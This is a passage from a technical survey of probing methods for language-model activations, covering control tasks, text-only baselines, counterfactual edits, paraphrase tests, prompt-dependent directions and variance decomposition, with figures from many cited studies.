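Conditional probing deals with this directly. Hewitt and colleagues start from a problem with subtracting the score of a baseline. Imagine a layer that encodes part of speech only where the word leaves it open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Few words are this ambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one that just sees the word, and subtraction would give a negative result for a layer that contains something useful. They therefore give the baseline *B*, here the word's own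 vector, to both probes. The first probe sees *B* together with the activation, and the second sees *B* together with zeros. The difference between their scores estimates

*I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z|B) − H_V(Z|B,h)*,

which is the usable information that the activation adds to the baseline.

For broad part-of-speech categories, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for ELMo's layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 was still slightly ahead, but about half of its lead under simple subtraction had come from information already in the word. In RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, the information that context adds about parts of speech persisted into deep layers, although simple subtraction had suggested a decline. For named entities and sentiment, conditional probing did not change the pattern across layers.

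### A probe that control tasks seem to misjudge

Control tasks assume that accuracy on random labels reflects the probe's own ability to learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this assumption fails. They place trained vectors in front of the text, and the language model itself, GPT-2, produces the label without a separate classifier.

On the control task, the prompting method reached 74.48%, compared with 69.58% for a probe with hidden layers and 48.75% for a linear one. Its selectivity was the lowest of the three, at 19.80 points, which suggests that it is the most able to learn a task by itself. Li and colleagues then replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, so that there was no linguistic knowledge to find. The prompting method got just 13.14% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag.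 The other two got 47.89% and 38.84%, so by this test prompting is the least able to learn a task by itself.

The results on random tags explain part of the contradiction. All three methods did worse on these tags with the random network, and prompting's accuracy fell to 7.66%. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on how well the activations preserve word identity, not only on the probe. Comparisons with the random network can also be misleading. Prompting relies on the language model to do the computation, so it could fail simply because a random network doesn't work. The two controls limit the probe in different ways, so when they disagree it is better to report both than to choose one.

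### Adapting the control to the suspected shortcut

In recent work, researchers often worry about shortcuts other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took an activation from one token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the same model had to answer immediately. If the model then answered correctly, they labeled the activation "recovering". A linear probe predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 across 25 tasks for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

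Activations from early in the reasoning are more often labeled as recovering, so a probe might only be estimating the token's position. This makes position a nuisance attribute, a property that differs from the target but may vary with it. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for it. The first gives all activations at the same position one random label, just as Hewitt and Liang gave one to all occurrences of a word. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but leaves nothing else for a probe to learn.

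For Llama, the control probes had average AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.55, giving selectivities of 0.22 and 0.28. Position helps a little, but most of the probe's advantage over chance remains. Results varied by task. On questions about causes, the probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.52 and a selectivity of −0.02 against the first control, so there is hardly any evidence of decodability on that task. The probes might also use shortcuts other than position, such as whether a token is a number, which these controls don't test.

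### Text-only baselines

A more general test for shortcuts is to train a classifier on the text alone. This classifier usually counts words and short phrases, giving more weight to rarer ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms both a text classifier and a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

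Text classifiers often do surprisingly well. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6% accuracy, while a classifier using only word counts reached 54.6%. Chance was 10%, so the classifier's margin over chance was more than four fifths of the probe's. The gap depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.90. For sentiment they reached 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that used activations, probably because counting words misses the meaning of phrases like "not bad".

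The text classifier also needs to see the same text as the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes for a model's decision about whether to intervene beat a text classifier modestly before the model reasoned and by much more afterwards. The classifier saw only the prompt, while the later activations also reflected the model's written reasoning. The larger gain could mean that the decision forms during the reasoning, but part of it might come from information that a classifier could also find in that text.

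The comparison is more demanding when the wording of the texts points to the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, as a booking does. The probes read the activations at the end of the request, before the model began to answer. On 920 ordinary requests, probes on four models got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. The best text-only baseline reached 86.0%, so wording alone was enough to label most of these requests correctly.

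Choo and colleagues then tested the probes on 220 misleading requests. One says that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many it lists. The answer is in the request, but the report's title suggests that answering requires a check of live inventory. On this set the probes got all three labels right 58% to 62% of the time. Classifiers that used words, short phrases or sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate network trained to summarize sentences) got 36% to 39%. The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 points to at least 20, so they must respond to something that these baselines miss. But their accuracy also fell by about a third, which suggests that they had relied on some of the same cues as the baselines. Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, so the drop may be larger or smaller on misleading requests from real users.

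### What a controlled score supports

Pimentel and colleagues' argument also limits what text-only baselines can show. A model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough text classifier could match any probe on them. This is roughly what happened when Kirin's probe for correct answers was compared with a language model trained on the visible tokens. If a probe beats word counts, the property is easier to read from the activations than from word counts, but a stronger baseline might close the gap.

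Choo and colleagues' result for Llama 3.1 8B supports the claim that, on 220 misleading requests, linear probes on activations from before the answer identify all three requirements 60% of the time, compared with 39% for the best of three text-only classifiers. A fair shorter version is that the requirements are partly decodable from the activations, beyond what these classifiers can predict from the wording. Saying "the model knows what the request requires" would go further than the evidence, since Choo and colleagues didn't test whether the models use this information to choose a tool, and accurate probes are only weak evidence of use.

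A score no better than the control shows only that this kind of probe, trained on this much data, found nothing beyond what the control could explain. A conditional probe might still find something if the activations contain only information that the baseline lacks.

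## Editing the text to separate meaning from wording

A text-only baseline measures how well the wording of a text predicts a label, but not whether a particular probe relies on that wording. To test that, researchers can change either the wording or the concept while keeping the other fixed, as in the Tylenol sentences, and check whether the probe's score changes.

Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. One review says that the waiter was attentive and the pasta superb. If we change "superb" to "bland", the review is just as positive about the service, so the probe's score shouldn't fall. But people who enjoy the food tend to praise the service too, so a probe trained on ordinary reviews may have learned a mixture of the two. Testing it on more ordinary reviews won't reveal this, because the mixture also predicts praise for the service well there.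 Praise for the food is a nuisance attribute that is part of the review's meaning, not just its wording, but the same editing test works for both kinds of attribute.

### How two perfect probes can differ

Klein (2026) makes the point with a calculation in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let *T* be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and define *N* the same way for the food. One probe's score is *T*, and another's is *T* + 0.5*N*.

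| Service | Food | Score *T* | Score *T* + 0.5*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both probes rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. If the four kinds of review are equally common, the second probe's score averages 1.25 for good service and 0.25 for bad service, a gap of 1. Changing only the food changes the second probe's score by 0.5, half the gap, but doesn't change the first probe's score.

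Klein calls this dependence nuisance sensitivity. It is the average change in score when an edit flips only the nuisance attribute, divided by the gap between the two classes. At 0 the edits cause no net shift, and at 1 they shift the score as much as a change in the target concept would.

### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein measured nuisance sensitivity for probes on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings. Each setting paired a target with one nuisance attribute, and Klein varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training texts. The nuisance attribute matched the target in 90% of the texts in the most correlated version and 50% in the decorrelated version, where it was useless for predicting the target. A 90% match is plausible, since 85% of the surgeons in the biographies Klein used are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

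The edited restaurant reviews came from an earlier dataset, for which crowd workers had rewritten the originals. For the biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, first names and other gendered words. For Amazon product reviews, it replaced short phrases, for example "doesn't work" with "fails", which removes a negation. Two language models then compared each pair of texts, with no indication of which text was edited or what the edit was meant to change. Klein kept only the pairs in which both models rated the target as unchanged and the edited text as fluent as the original. For comparison, Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. Their median effect was between 0.01 and 0.06 of the gap between classes.

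In each setting, Klein trained 70 linear probes that differed in the layer they read and how they were fitted. The table gives the sensitivities of the probes that, after training on the 90% version, had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best probe's, to within 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance attribute | Edits kept | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service, in restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 41% | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
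| Surgeon or nurse, in biographies | Gender | 93% | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion, in Amazon reviews | Negation | 58% | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative opinion, in Amazon reviews | First person | 68% | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

The best service probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966. But when an edit changed only the opinion of the food, the scores of the equally accurate probes moved 54% to 83% of the way from one service class to the other. This range is rough because only nine probes qualified as equally accurate. For the biographies, 65 probes qualified, and their sensitivity to gender varied more than fourfold.

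Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't solve the problem. With Gemma, the more accurate service probes tended to be less sensitive to the food (rank correlation −0.61), but the more accurate occupation probes tended to be more sensitive to gender (+0.38). Editing the target doesn't help either, because every service probe with nearly the best AUROC responded strongly when an edit changed the opinion of the service, whether or not it also responded to the food.

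### Where the sensitivity comes from

The two Amazon settings help show why probes pick up a nuisance attribute. Negations appear in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones, while reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in both. Still, when Klein matched each attribute to the target in 90% of the training texts, the probes were more sensitive to the first person (median 0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (median 0.05 to 0.06). They had learned the first-person correlation from their training sample, even though it doesn't exist in ordinary reviews.

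Decorrelated training removed most of the effect. The net shift was at most 0.08 in either direction for the biographies and both Amazon settings, but still reached 0.28 for some Qwen probes on the restaurant reviews. Some reviews' scores rose and others fell, so the changes partly cancelled in the average. For Qwen, the median net shift was 0.07, but the median absolute change was 0.25.

Klein traces part of the remaining sensitivity to the geometry of the activations. The cosine of the angle between the service and food directions was between 0.65 and 0.83, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. A probe that takes the difference between the average activations for good and bad service will therefore also respond to the food, even if its training data are perfectly balanced.

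Researchers can't always collect balanced data, so Klein also tried to choose better probes from those trained on the 90% version. Klein first picked the probe with the highest AUROC on texts where the target and the nuisance attribute disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and complain about the food. A probe that relies on the food will do badly on these. For Qwen, compared with picking the most accurate probe overall, this reduced sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 for the restaurant reviews, from 0.22 to 0.13 for the biographies and from 0.17 to 0.11 for the first person. Klein then added probes trained on activations from which the average effect of the nuisance attribute had been subtracted. Choosing from this larger set in the same way reduced the three sensitivities to 0.34, 0.03 and 0.07, and the average loss in AUROC was never more than 0.007. Both methods need texts labelled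 for the nuisance attribute, but no edited texts.

### How clean the edits are

The results depend on each edit changing only one thing, and Klein acknowledges doubts about whether the edits did. The two judges often disagreed about which edits to accept. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted negation edits and rated 12% to 22% of them as wrong, usually because the edit had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact. For instance, "not good" and "bad" don't mean quite the same thing. Human labels were available only for the restaurant reviews, where 94% of the accepted edits were correct. Klein also tested only linear probes, on two models of similar size, and measured what in the text a probe's score tracks, not what the model does with the information.

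Some attributes are almost impossible to edit without changing the meaning. In a further experiment on toxic online comments, Klein replaced mentions of Muslims and LGBTQ people with mentions of Christians and straight people. The judges rejected 87% of these edits, mostly because they changed a claim about the group, not just its name. For example, a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple becomes a different accusation if the couple is straight. Klein therefore treats this experiment as secondary, but one result doesn't depend on the edits. After training on the 90% version, the most accurate probes usually gave higher toxicity scores to harmless comments about Muslims and LGBTQ people than to toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

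### Rewording true and false statements

A probe for truth might rely on many features of wording, so researchers often reword the whole text instead of editing one attribute. Some found that their probes failed almost completely on reworded text and others found hardly any effect, but they reworded the text in very different ways.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested ten models on four sets of true and false statements or answers. They added typos, inserted stray punctuation, translated the text into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also negated statements, which reverses the correct label. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score can't be due to training the probe only on the original wording.

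Haller and colleagues put these changes on one scale using perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. They then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on simple statements of fact started at 0.96 or more and fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of about −0.45 for both linear and nonlinear probes. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the slope was −1.76 for nonlinear probes.

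These slopes can rank models, but they don't measure how many points of AUROC were lost. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but some are as steep as −5.3, and a fully standardized slope with a single predictor can't go below −1. The slopes vary widely between models. On the simple statements, nonlinear probes had a slope of −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and only −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. The conclusion that truth representations collapse when the wording becomes unfamiliar is therefore too general, although it fits most of the models. A flat slope also doesn't indicate robustness if the probe was poor to begin with. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC started at just 0.59.

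The declines don't all have the same explanation. A typo in "Canberra" may prevent a model from recognizing the city, and so from telling whether a statement about it is true. That would be a failure to understand the sentence, rather than a sign that the model's representation of truth depends on wording. Translation is a more interesting case because it lowered the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B without raising the perplexity. Negation did not hurt probes on activations, although in Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier test an existing probe did no better than chance on negated sentences. Haller and colleagues infer that the trained probe was at fault and that the activations still distinguish true from false.

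### A near-perfect probe that failed on paraphrases

The largest drop comes from Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones, then used linear probes to classify which version had produced a given activation. On questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for every model.

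Zolfaghari then reworded 106 questions in three ways: substituting words, changing the sentence structure, and translating them into another language and back. The probe's direction, which came from the original questions, had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.59 on the reworded ones, barely above chance. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased.

There are reasons to doubt that the wording explains these scores. Zolfaghari lost access to the original computing environment, so the models in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings from those in the main experiment. There is also no score for the same 106 questions in their original wording, so we can't tell whether the probe worked on these models at all. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was similar after all three kinds of edit, at 0.587 after substituting words, 0.593 after changing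 the structure and 0.579 after translating back and forth. If the wording were to blame, we would expect substituting a few words to lower the score less than translating back and forth.

In the main experiment, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on exam questions in subjects such as physics and world history. It would be strange for a direction to work on completely different questions but fail when a few words change. A mismatch between the two sets of models would explain both results. The rewording test is weak evidence that the direction depends on phrasing until someone repeats it with the original wording as a baseline.

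### A probe that barely noticed its paraphrases

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *The Confidence Manifold*. Their probes use the model's activation at the last token of a question and suggested answer to predict whether the answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across eleven models.

Cho and colleagues ran the paraphrase test on one of these models, Qwen2-7B. They used five versions of every answer, the original and four that put a stock phrase in front of it, such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put". A probe trained on the original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on these versions for questions it had not seen. They describe this as a 7.2% drop, but that is relative to the probe's score of 0.998 on its own training data. On unseen questions in their original wording, which is the fairer comparison, the same model's AUROC was 0.94, give or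 take 0.02, so the stock phrases made little or no difference.

They also measured how much the activations varied between versions of the same answer (a variance of 243) and between different answers (4,224). Differences between versions therefore made up 5.4% of the total. This figure applies only to a small subspace that the researchers chose because it separates correct from incorrect answers. Such a subspace leaves out much of the variation unrelated to correctness, including variation due to wording.

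The larger problem is that these paraphrases only put a stock phrase before the answer, leaving the answer's own words and their order unchanged. The probe reads the activation after the answer. The test makes it unlikely that the probe relies on how an answer begins, but the probe could still depend on particular words within the answer.

| Study | What changed | New probe for the altered text? | Result |
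|---|---|---|---|
| Haller and colleagues | Spelling, punctuation, word order or language | Yes | AUROC falls for most models as the text becomes more unusual |
| Zolfaghari | Words and sentence structure of the question | No | AUROC of 0.52–0.59, with no baseline for the original wording |
| Cho and colleagues | A stock phrase before an unchanged answer | No | AUROC of 0.926, compared with about 0.94 for the original wording |

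These results are therefore compatible. Adding an introductory phrase barely affects a correctness probe, while severe distortion usually makes truth harder to read even with a new probe. None of the three reliably measures how well a probe trained on one wording works on a natural rewording of the same claim, which is the case that matters most in practice. Haller and colleagues say they didn't try this because it is hard to automatically produce paraphrases that keep the meaning but differ enough from the original.

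Larger changes matter for probes trained on a single dataset. When Cho and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA probes to three other sets of questions, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. The new questions differed in subject and format as well as wording, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the failure. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, also report limits on how universal truth directions are.

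### Directions that depend on the prompt

The edits described so far change the texts to which researchers apply a finished probe. The wording of the examples used to build a direction also matters. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually build such a direction by averaging the activations over prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average over prompts that look like ordinary use. They then measure how well it separates other test questions from real user requests. With this method, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the score rises with model size, while Manek found the opposite.

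A test can be announced in many ways, and nothing in the method determines which to use. Noël wrote six announcements and six descriptions of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task inside each prompt was identical, character for character, so any difference between the resulting directions had to come from the words around it.

When Noël kept the same pair of wordings and used different tasks, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Changing the pair of wordings lowered the average cosine to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. About 27% of the directions' variance was still shared by all 36 pairs, while 40% was specific to the announcement of the test and 32% to the description of ordinary use. The shared part might reflect evaluation awareness, or something else that all the announcements have in common.

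The wording also determined how the score changed with model size. Noël tested four versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between score and size was positive for 21 of the pairs of wordings and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Changing only the description of ordinary use, with the same announcement, moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. A correlation across four models could easily be due to chance, but Noël got similar slopes for each pair from two separate halves of the test data. Two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations. The results of Chaudhary and colleagues and of Manek both lie within the range Noël found, so their choice of prompts could explain their disagreement.

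Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between the four models. Much more came from how each model responded to each wording, so different pairs of wordings ranked the models differently. The comparison therefore improves with more wordings but hardly at all with more test questions. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would need about nine pairs of wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. If they differ only as much as they did in this experiment, no number of wordings would be enough without more test questions.

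The test data also mix meaning with wording, since one kind of text consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built directions from Manek's examples after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive, so that the directions carried no information about evaluation. They still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Noël concludes that the method can't support comparisons between models if it uses a single pair of wordings. Models may still represent that someone is testing them, and the experiment was not designed to settle that.

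Researchers use the same subtraction to find directions for truthfulness and for refusing requests. Noël didn't repeat the full experiment for these, so we don't know whether they depend on the prompt to the same extent. It would be easy to check by writing several versions of the contrasting prompts and comparing the directions.

### Nuisance attributes that nobody has named

Each of these tests covers only the differences that someone thought to vary. Klein's test of sensitivity to gender does not measure sensitivity to a biography's length or the writer's nationality. Klein therefore considers passing such a test necessary but not sufficient to show that a probe measures its concept.

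Zolfaghari tested an honesty probe with several controls. The probe didn't seem to rely on answer length, since length alone predicted the label no better than chance and matching the lengths barely changed the result. It did nearly as well when the training and test data shared no questions. Zolfaghari then trained two more versions of each model on random sets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell these versions apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Any additional training seems to leave a recognizable trace in the activations. The trace's direction was almost at right angles to the supposed honesty direction, so it probably doesn't account for the whole result. But removing it did make the honesty probe less confident, and the earlier controls alone would not have revealed it.

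Paraphrasing changes many features of the wording at once, without anyone having to list them, while a single-attribute edit changes only one. It doesn't change the topic or how widely people believe the claim. TruthfulQA partly addresses how widely claims are believed, because its incorrect answers are often popular misconceptions. A probe could still score well on it by detecting the cautious tone in which people tend to correct misconceptions, and a paraphrase that kept this tone would not reveal that the probe was relying on it.

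## Measuring how much of a representation a concept accounts for

A probe can pass all of these editing tests without showing how much of the activation its concept accounts for. The probe's score doesn't show this either, because a concept that is easier to read doesn't necessarily account for more of the activation. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. A linear probe on its activations identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy, but the phone (the individual speech sound, such as "s" or "ee") with only 70.3%.

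These figures don't imply that speakers account for more of the activations than phones do. The two tasks differ in difficulty and in their number of possible answers. Each score also comes from the layer where that probe did best, which was layer 12 for speakers and layer 9 for phones. The speaker probe reached 63.6% in layer 9. Even within one layer, a probe's score doesn't depend on how much of the activation is irrelevant to its task, because the probe can ignore that part.

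### Predicting the activations from the concepts

Shen and colleagues reverse the usual probe to put several concepts on one scale. An ordinary probe predicts a label from an activation, while their encoding probe uses linear regression to predict the whole activation from known features of the input. They measure its error as the unexplained variance, *UV = 1 − R²*, where *R²* is the fraction of variance explained. Anthropic's researchers also used *R²* for their reconstructed activations. A UV of 0 means the features predict the activations perfectly, and a UV of 1 means they do no better than guessing the average.

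To find one concept's contribution, Shen and colleagues leave out its features, retrain the probe and measure how much the UV rises. Suppose the UV is 0.60 with all the features, 0.70 without the features that describe the word, and 0.63 without those that describe its grammar. Then 10% of the variance can be explained only by the word features, and 3% only by the grammar features. If leaving out both sets raises the UV to 0.80, a rise of 20 points, then either set could explain another 7%, which leaving out one set at a time would miss.

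In the original wav2vec2, leaving out the speaker raised the UV less than leaving out either the phones or acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness. The speaker therefore contributed less to the activations, despite its higher decoding score. Shen and colleagues then trained a copy of the model to identify speakers. In the top four layers of this copy, the full list of features explained most of the variance, but without the speaker it explained almost none. Leaving out the phones made hardly any difference in those layers, although an ordinary probe could still decode phones from them more accurately than always guessing the most common phone.

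For BERT, Shen and colleagues compared grammatical features, such as part of speech and depth in the sentence's tree, with a standard vector for each word that is the same in every sentence. Leaving out either set raised the UV, though leaving out the word vectors raised it more. They conclude that BERT's activations contain grammatical information beyond what comes with the word. Doubt about this had led Hewitt and Liang to propose control tasks. But the word vectors don't fully capture the word. A linear classifier could predict the part of speech from them only 63% of the time, so the grammatical features may partly supply information about the word itself that the vectors lack.

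The size of a contribution also depends on how much detail the researchers use to describe the concept. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers each to 25, the vectors' contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. They therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than rankings of different features within one model.

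This matters for a concept like deception, which researchers usually describe with a single yes-or-no label. A regression on such a label can predict only two activations, the average for each class. If a fraction *p* of the texts are deceptive and the class averages are a distance *d* apart, the label explains *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² of the total variance. A description of the words in the same texts that uses a hundred numbers will nearly always explain more, regardless of how the model represents deception.

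### Why a small share can be easy to read

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +10 or −10 depending on the wording of the text, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on the meaning. If all four combinations are equally common, the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so wording accounts for 99% of the total variance. Yet a probe that reads only the second coordinate identifies the meaning correctly every time.

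Decoding depends on how far apart the two meanings are relative to the noise in the same direction. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the second coordinate, the meanings are 20 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is still practically 1. With a standard deviation of 2, they are one standard deviation apart and the AUROC falls to about 0.76. Meaning accounts for roughly 1% of the variance in both cases. The strength of the encoding in the invented example of threatening messages likewise does not depend on variation in other directions, whereas a share of variance compares the concept with everything else in the activation.

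In real networks, a concept can also account for a small share of the variance even when it is central to what the network is trained to do. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups the activations near the end of several language models by which token came next in the text. In all but one model, differences within these groups made up 79% to 91% of the variance, so the identity of the next token, which these models learn to predict, accounted for only 9% to 21%. This is partly because the next token is often unpredictable, but the activations evidently contain a great deal besides the prediction.

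A feature may account for a large share of a representation's variance just because it is simple. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), networks learned to compute both an easy and a more complex feature of their input, and the easy one accounted for more of the variance. Training a network on the complex feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) divides up the variance in models that reason in activations instead of words, and finds so little consistent structure that it calls this kind of breakdown uninformative by itself.

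### Shares of form and meaning

In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in a model's activations comes from the wording of a problem. They generated 100 problems about logic circuits and wrote each one in 15 formats, including plain English, Boolean expressions and a matrix of connections. Every problem asked how many of the circuit's outputs would change if one input were flipped. They ran the problems through Qwen3-32B and averaged the last-layer activations over each prompt. Differences between formats accounted for 96.8% of the variance in these averages, and differences between problems in the same format accounted for the other 3.2%.

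Yang and colleagues argue that a model with a format-independent notion of a logic circuit would place the same problem at nearby points in every format. They conclude that the geometry must reflect how a question is written, not what it means. The two-coordinate activation above is a counterexample, because its meaning coordinate is the same in both wordings but they still form widely separated clusters. Yang and colleagues didn't train a probe to test whether the remaining 3.2% identifies the circuit consistently across formats.

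The experiment's design also made a high share for format likely. The average prompt ranged from about 250 tokens in one format to about 2,000 in another, and much of each prompt was notation specific to its format. Averaging over all the tokens therefore mixes the content with a lot of notation. Format already accounted for 97.8% of the variance at layer 0, before the model had combined information from different tokens. The content varied little, because all the problems were circuits of similar size with the same type of question. A more varied set of problems would probably have given content a larger share in the same model.

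The separation also doesn't explain why some formats are harder for the model. Qwen3-32B solved all the problems written as Boolean expressions but only 12.5% of those written as a trace of signals, even though both formats formed distinct clusters.

Experiments with computer code suggest that models can share content across formats. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal state so that it would write a program for a different function, such as multiplying digits instead of adding them. They estimated the change only from prompts about other programming languages. In the three language models they selected for this test, it generally worked almost as well as a change estimated from the same programming language. The experiment used only four programming tasks, but the result would be hard to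 explain if the models represented the function entirely separately for each programming language.

*Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues, 2025) compares form and meaning without measuring variance. Each test uses three sentences, A, B and X, and checks whether the activation for X is closer to the activation for A than to the one for B.

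- To test for language, A could be "It rained all night" and B its French translation. X should be closer to A, which is also in English. A and B mean the same thing, so meaning favors neither.
- To test for meaning, A could be "Le magasin est fermé", the French translation of X, and B an unrelated French sentence. X should again be closer to A, and this time language favors neither.

Guessing would be right half the time on either test. De Seyssel and colleagues applied both to XLM-R, a multilingual model with 12 layers, using 36 languages and about 100,000 sets of sentences for each pair of languages. Scores on the language test were highest in the lower layers. Scores on the meaning test rose quickly with depth and stayed high in the upper layers, dropping slightly in the last. Layers that scored higher on one test tended to score lower on the other (rank correlation −0.66), but several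 middle layers scored moderately well on both.

These tests record which sentence is closer, not by how much, so they don't measure what share of the variance a meaning accounts for. But they can detect a meaning that accounts for very little of it, because a large difference between languages affects both distances about equally. The same method would test Yang and colleagues' claim more fairly, by checking whether a circuit written as a Boolean expression is closer to its own connection matrix than to another circuit's.

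### Dividing a word's activation into parts

Form and meaning may also combine in ways that a two-way division misses. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied words such as "walk" that can be either nouns or verbs. They averaged the activations for each word in each role and split every average into a part for the word, a part for the role and a remainder specific to the combination, called the interaction. Suppose one coordinate has these averages:

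| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| walk | 5 | 9 |
| run | 1 | 3 |

The overall average is 4.5. "Walk" averages 7, which is 2.5 higher, and verbs average 6, which is 1.5 higher. Adding both differences to the overall average gives a prediction of 8.5 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 0.5.

Houghton and colleagues applied this to 78 words in six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the last layer, the word accounted for 19% to 36% of the variance between tokens, its part of speech for 2% to 3%, and the interaction between the two for 3% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% came from differences between contexts in which the same word appeared as the same part of speech.

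They then removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general and trained probes to distinguish the noun and verb uses of each word. In the largest model from each of the two families, the probes were right 90% and 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so part of speech is easy to decode even without the shared direction. Some of this accuracy may come from traces of the preceding words, since "walk" is a noun after "the" and a verb after "to". Houghton and colleagues found that a linear prediction from the preceding activation explained only 11% to 21% of the interaction, but the probes' input also included the rest of the activation.

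The shares also depend on where one measures them. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token, and this matrix amplifies some directions more than others. In one family of models, part of speech accounted for 5% to 7% of the variance not due to context when measured before this step, and 12% to 15% when measured after it. A concept with a small share in one layer can therefore have a larger share in the numbers the next step uses.

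### Whether a concept has a single subspace

Researchers often write about "the" direction for a concept, as if there were only one to find. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested this by comparing methods of finding concept subspaces. They trained new classifiers on the part of the activation inside each subspace and on the part outside it, and defined four measures:

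- Retention is how accurately one can predict the concept from inside the subspace.
- Leakage is how accurately one can predict the concept from outside it.
- Purity is the error rate when predicting a different concept from inside the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate when predicting that other concept from outside it.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues looked for a subspace for gender in BERT's activations for short biographies, with the person's profession as the other concept. Their methods included logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, and LEACE, a method developed for erasing concepts. The table gives the results in percent.

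| Measure | Logistic regression | LEACE | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Leakage | 98.7 | 58.6 | 53.5 |
| Purity | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference | 25.5 | 26.5 | 25.3 |

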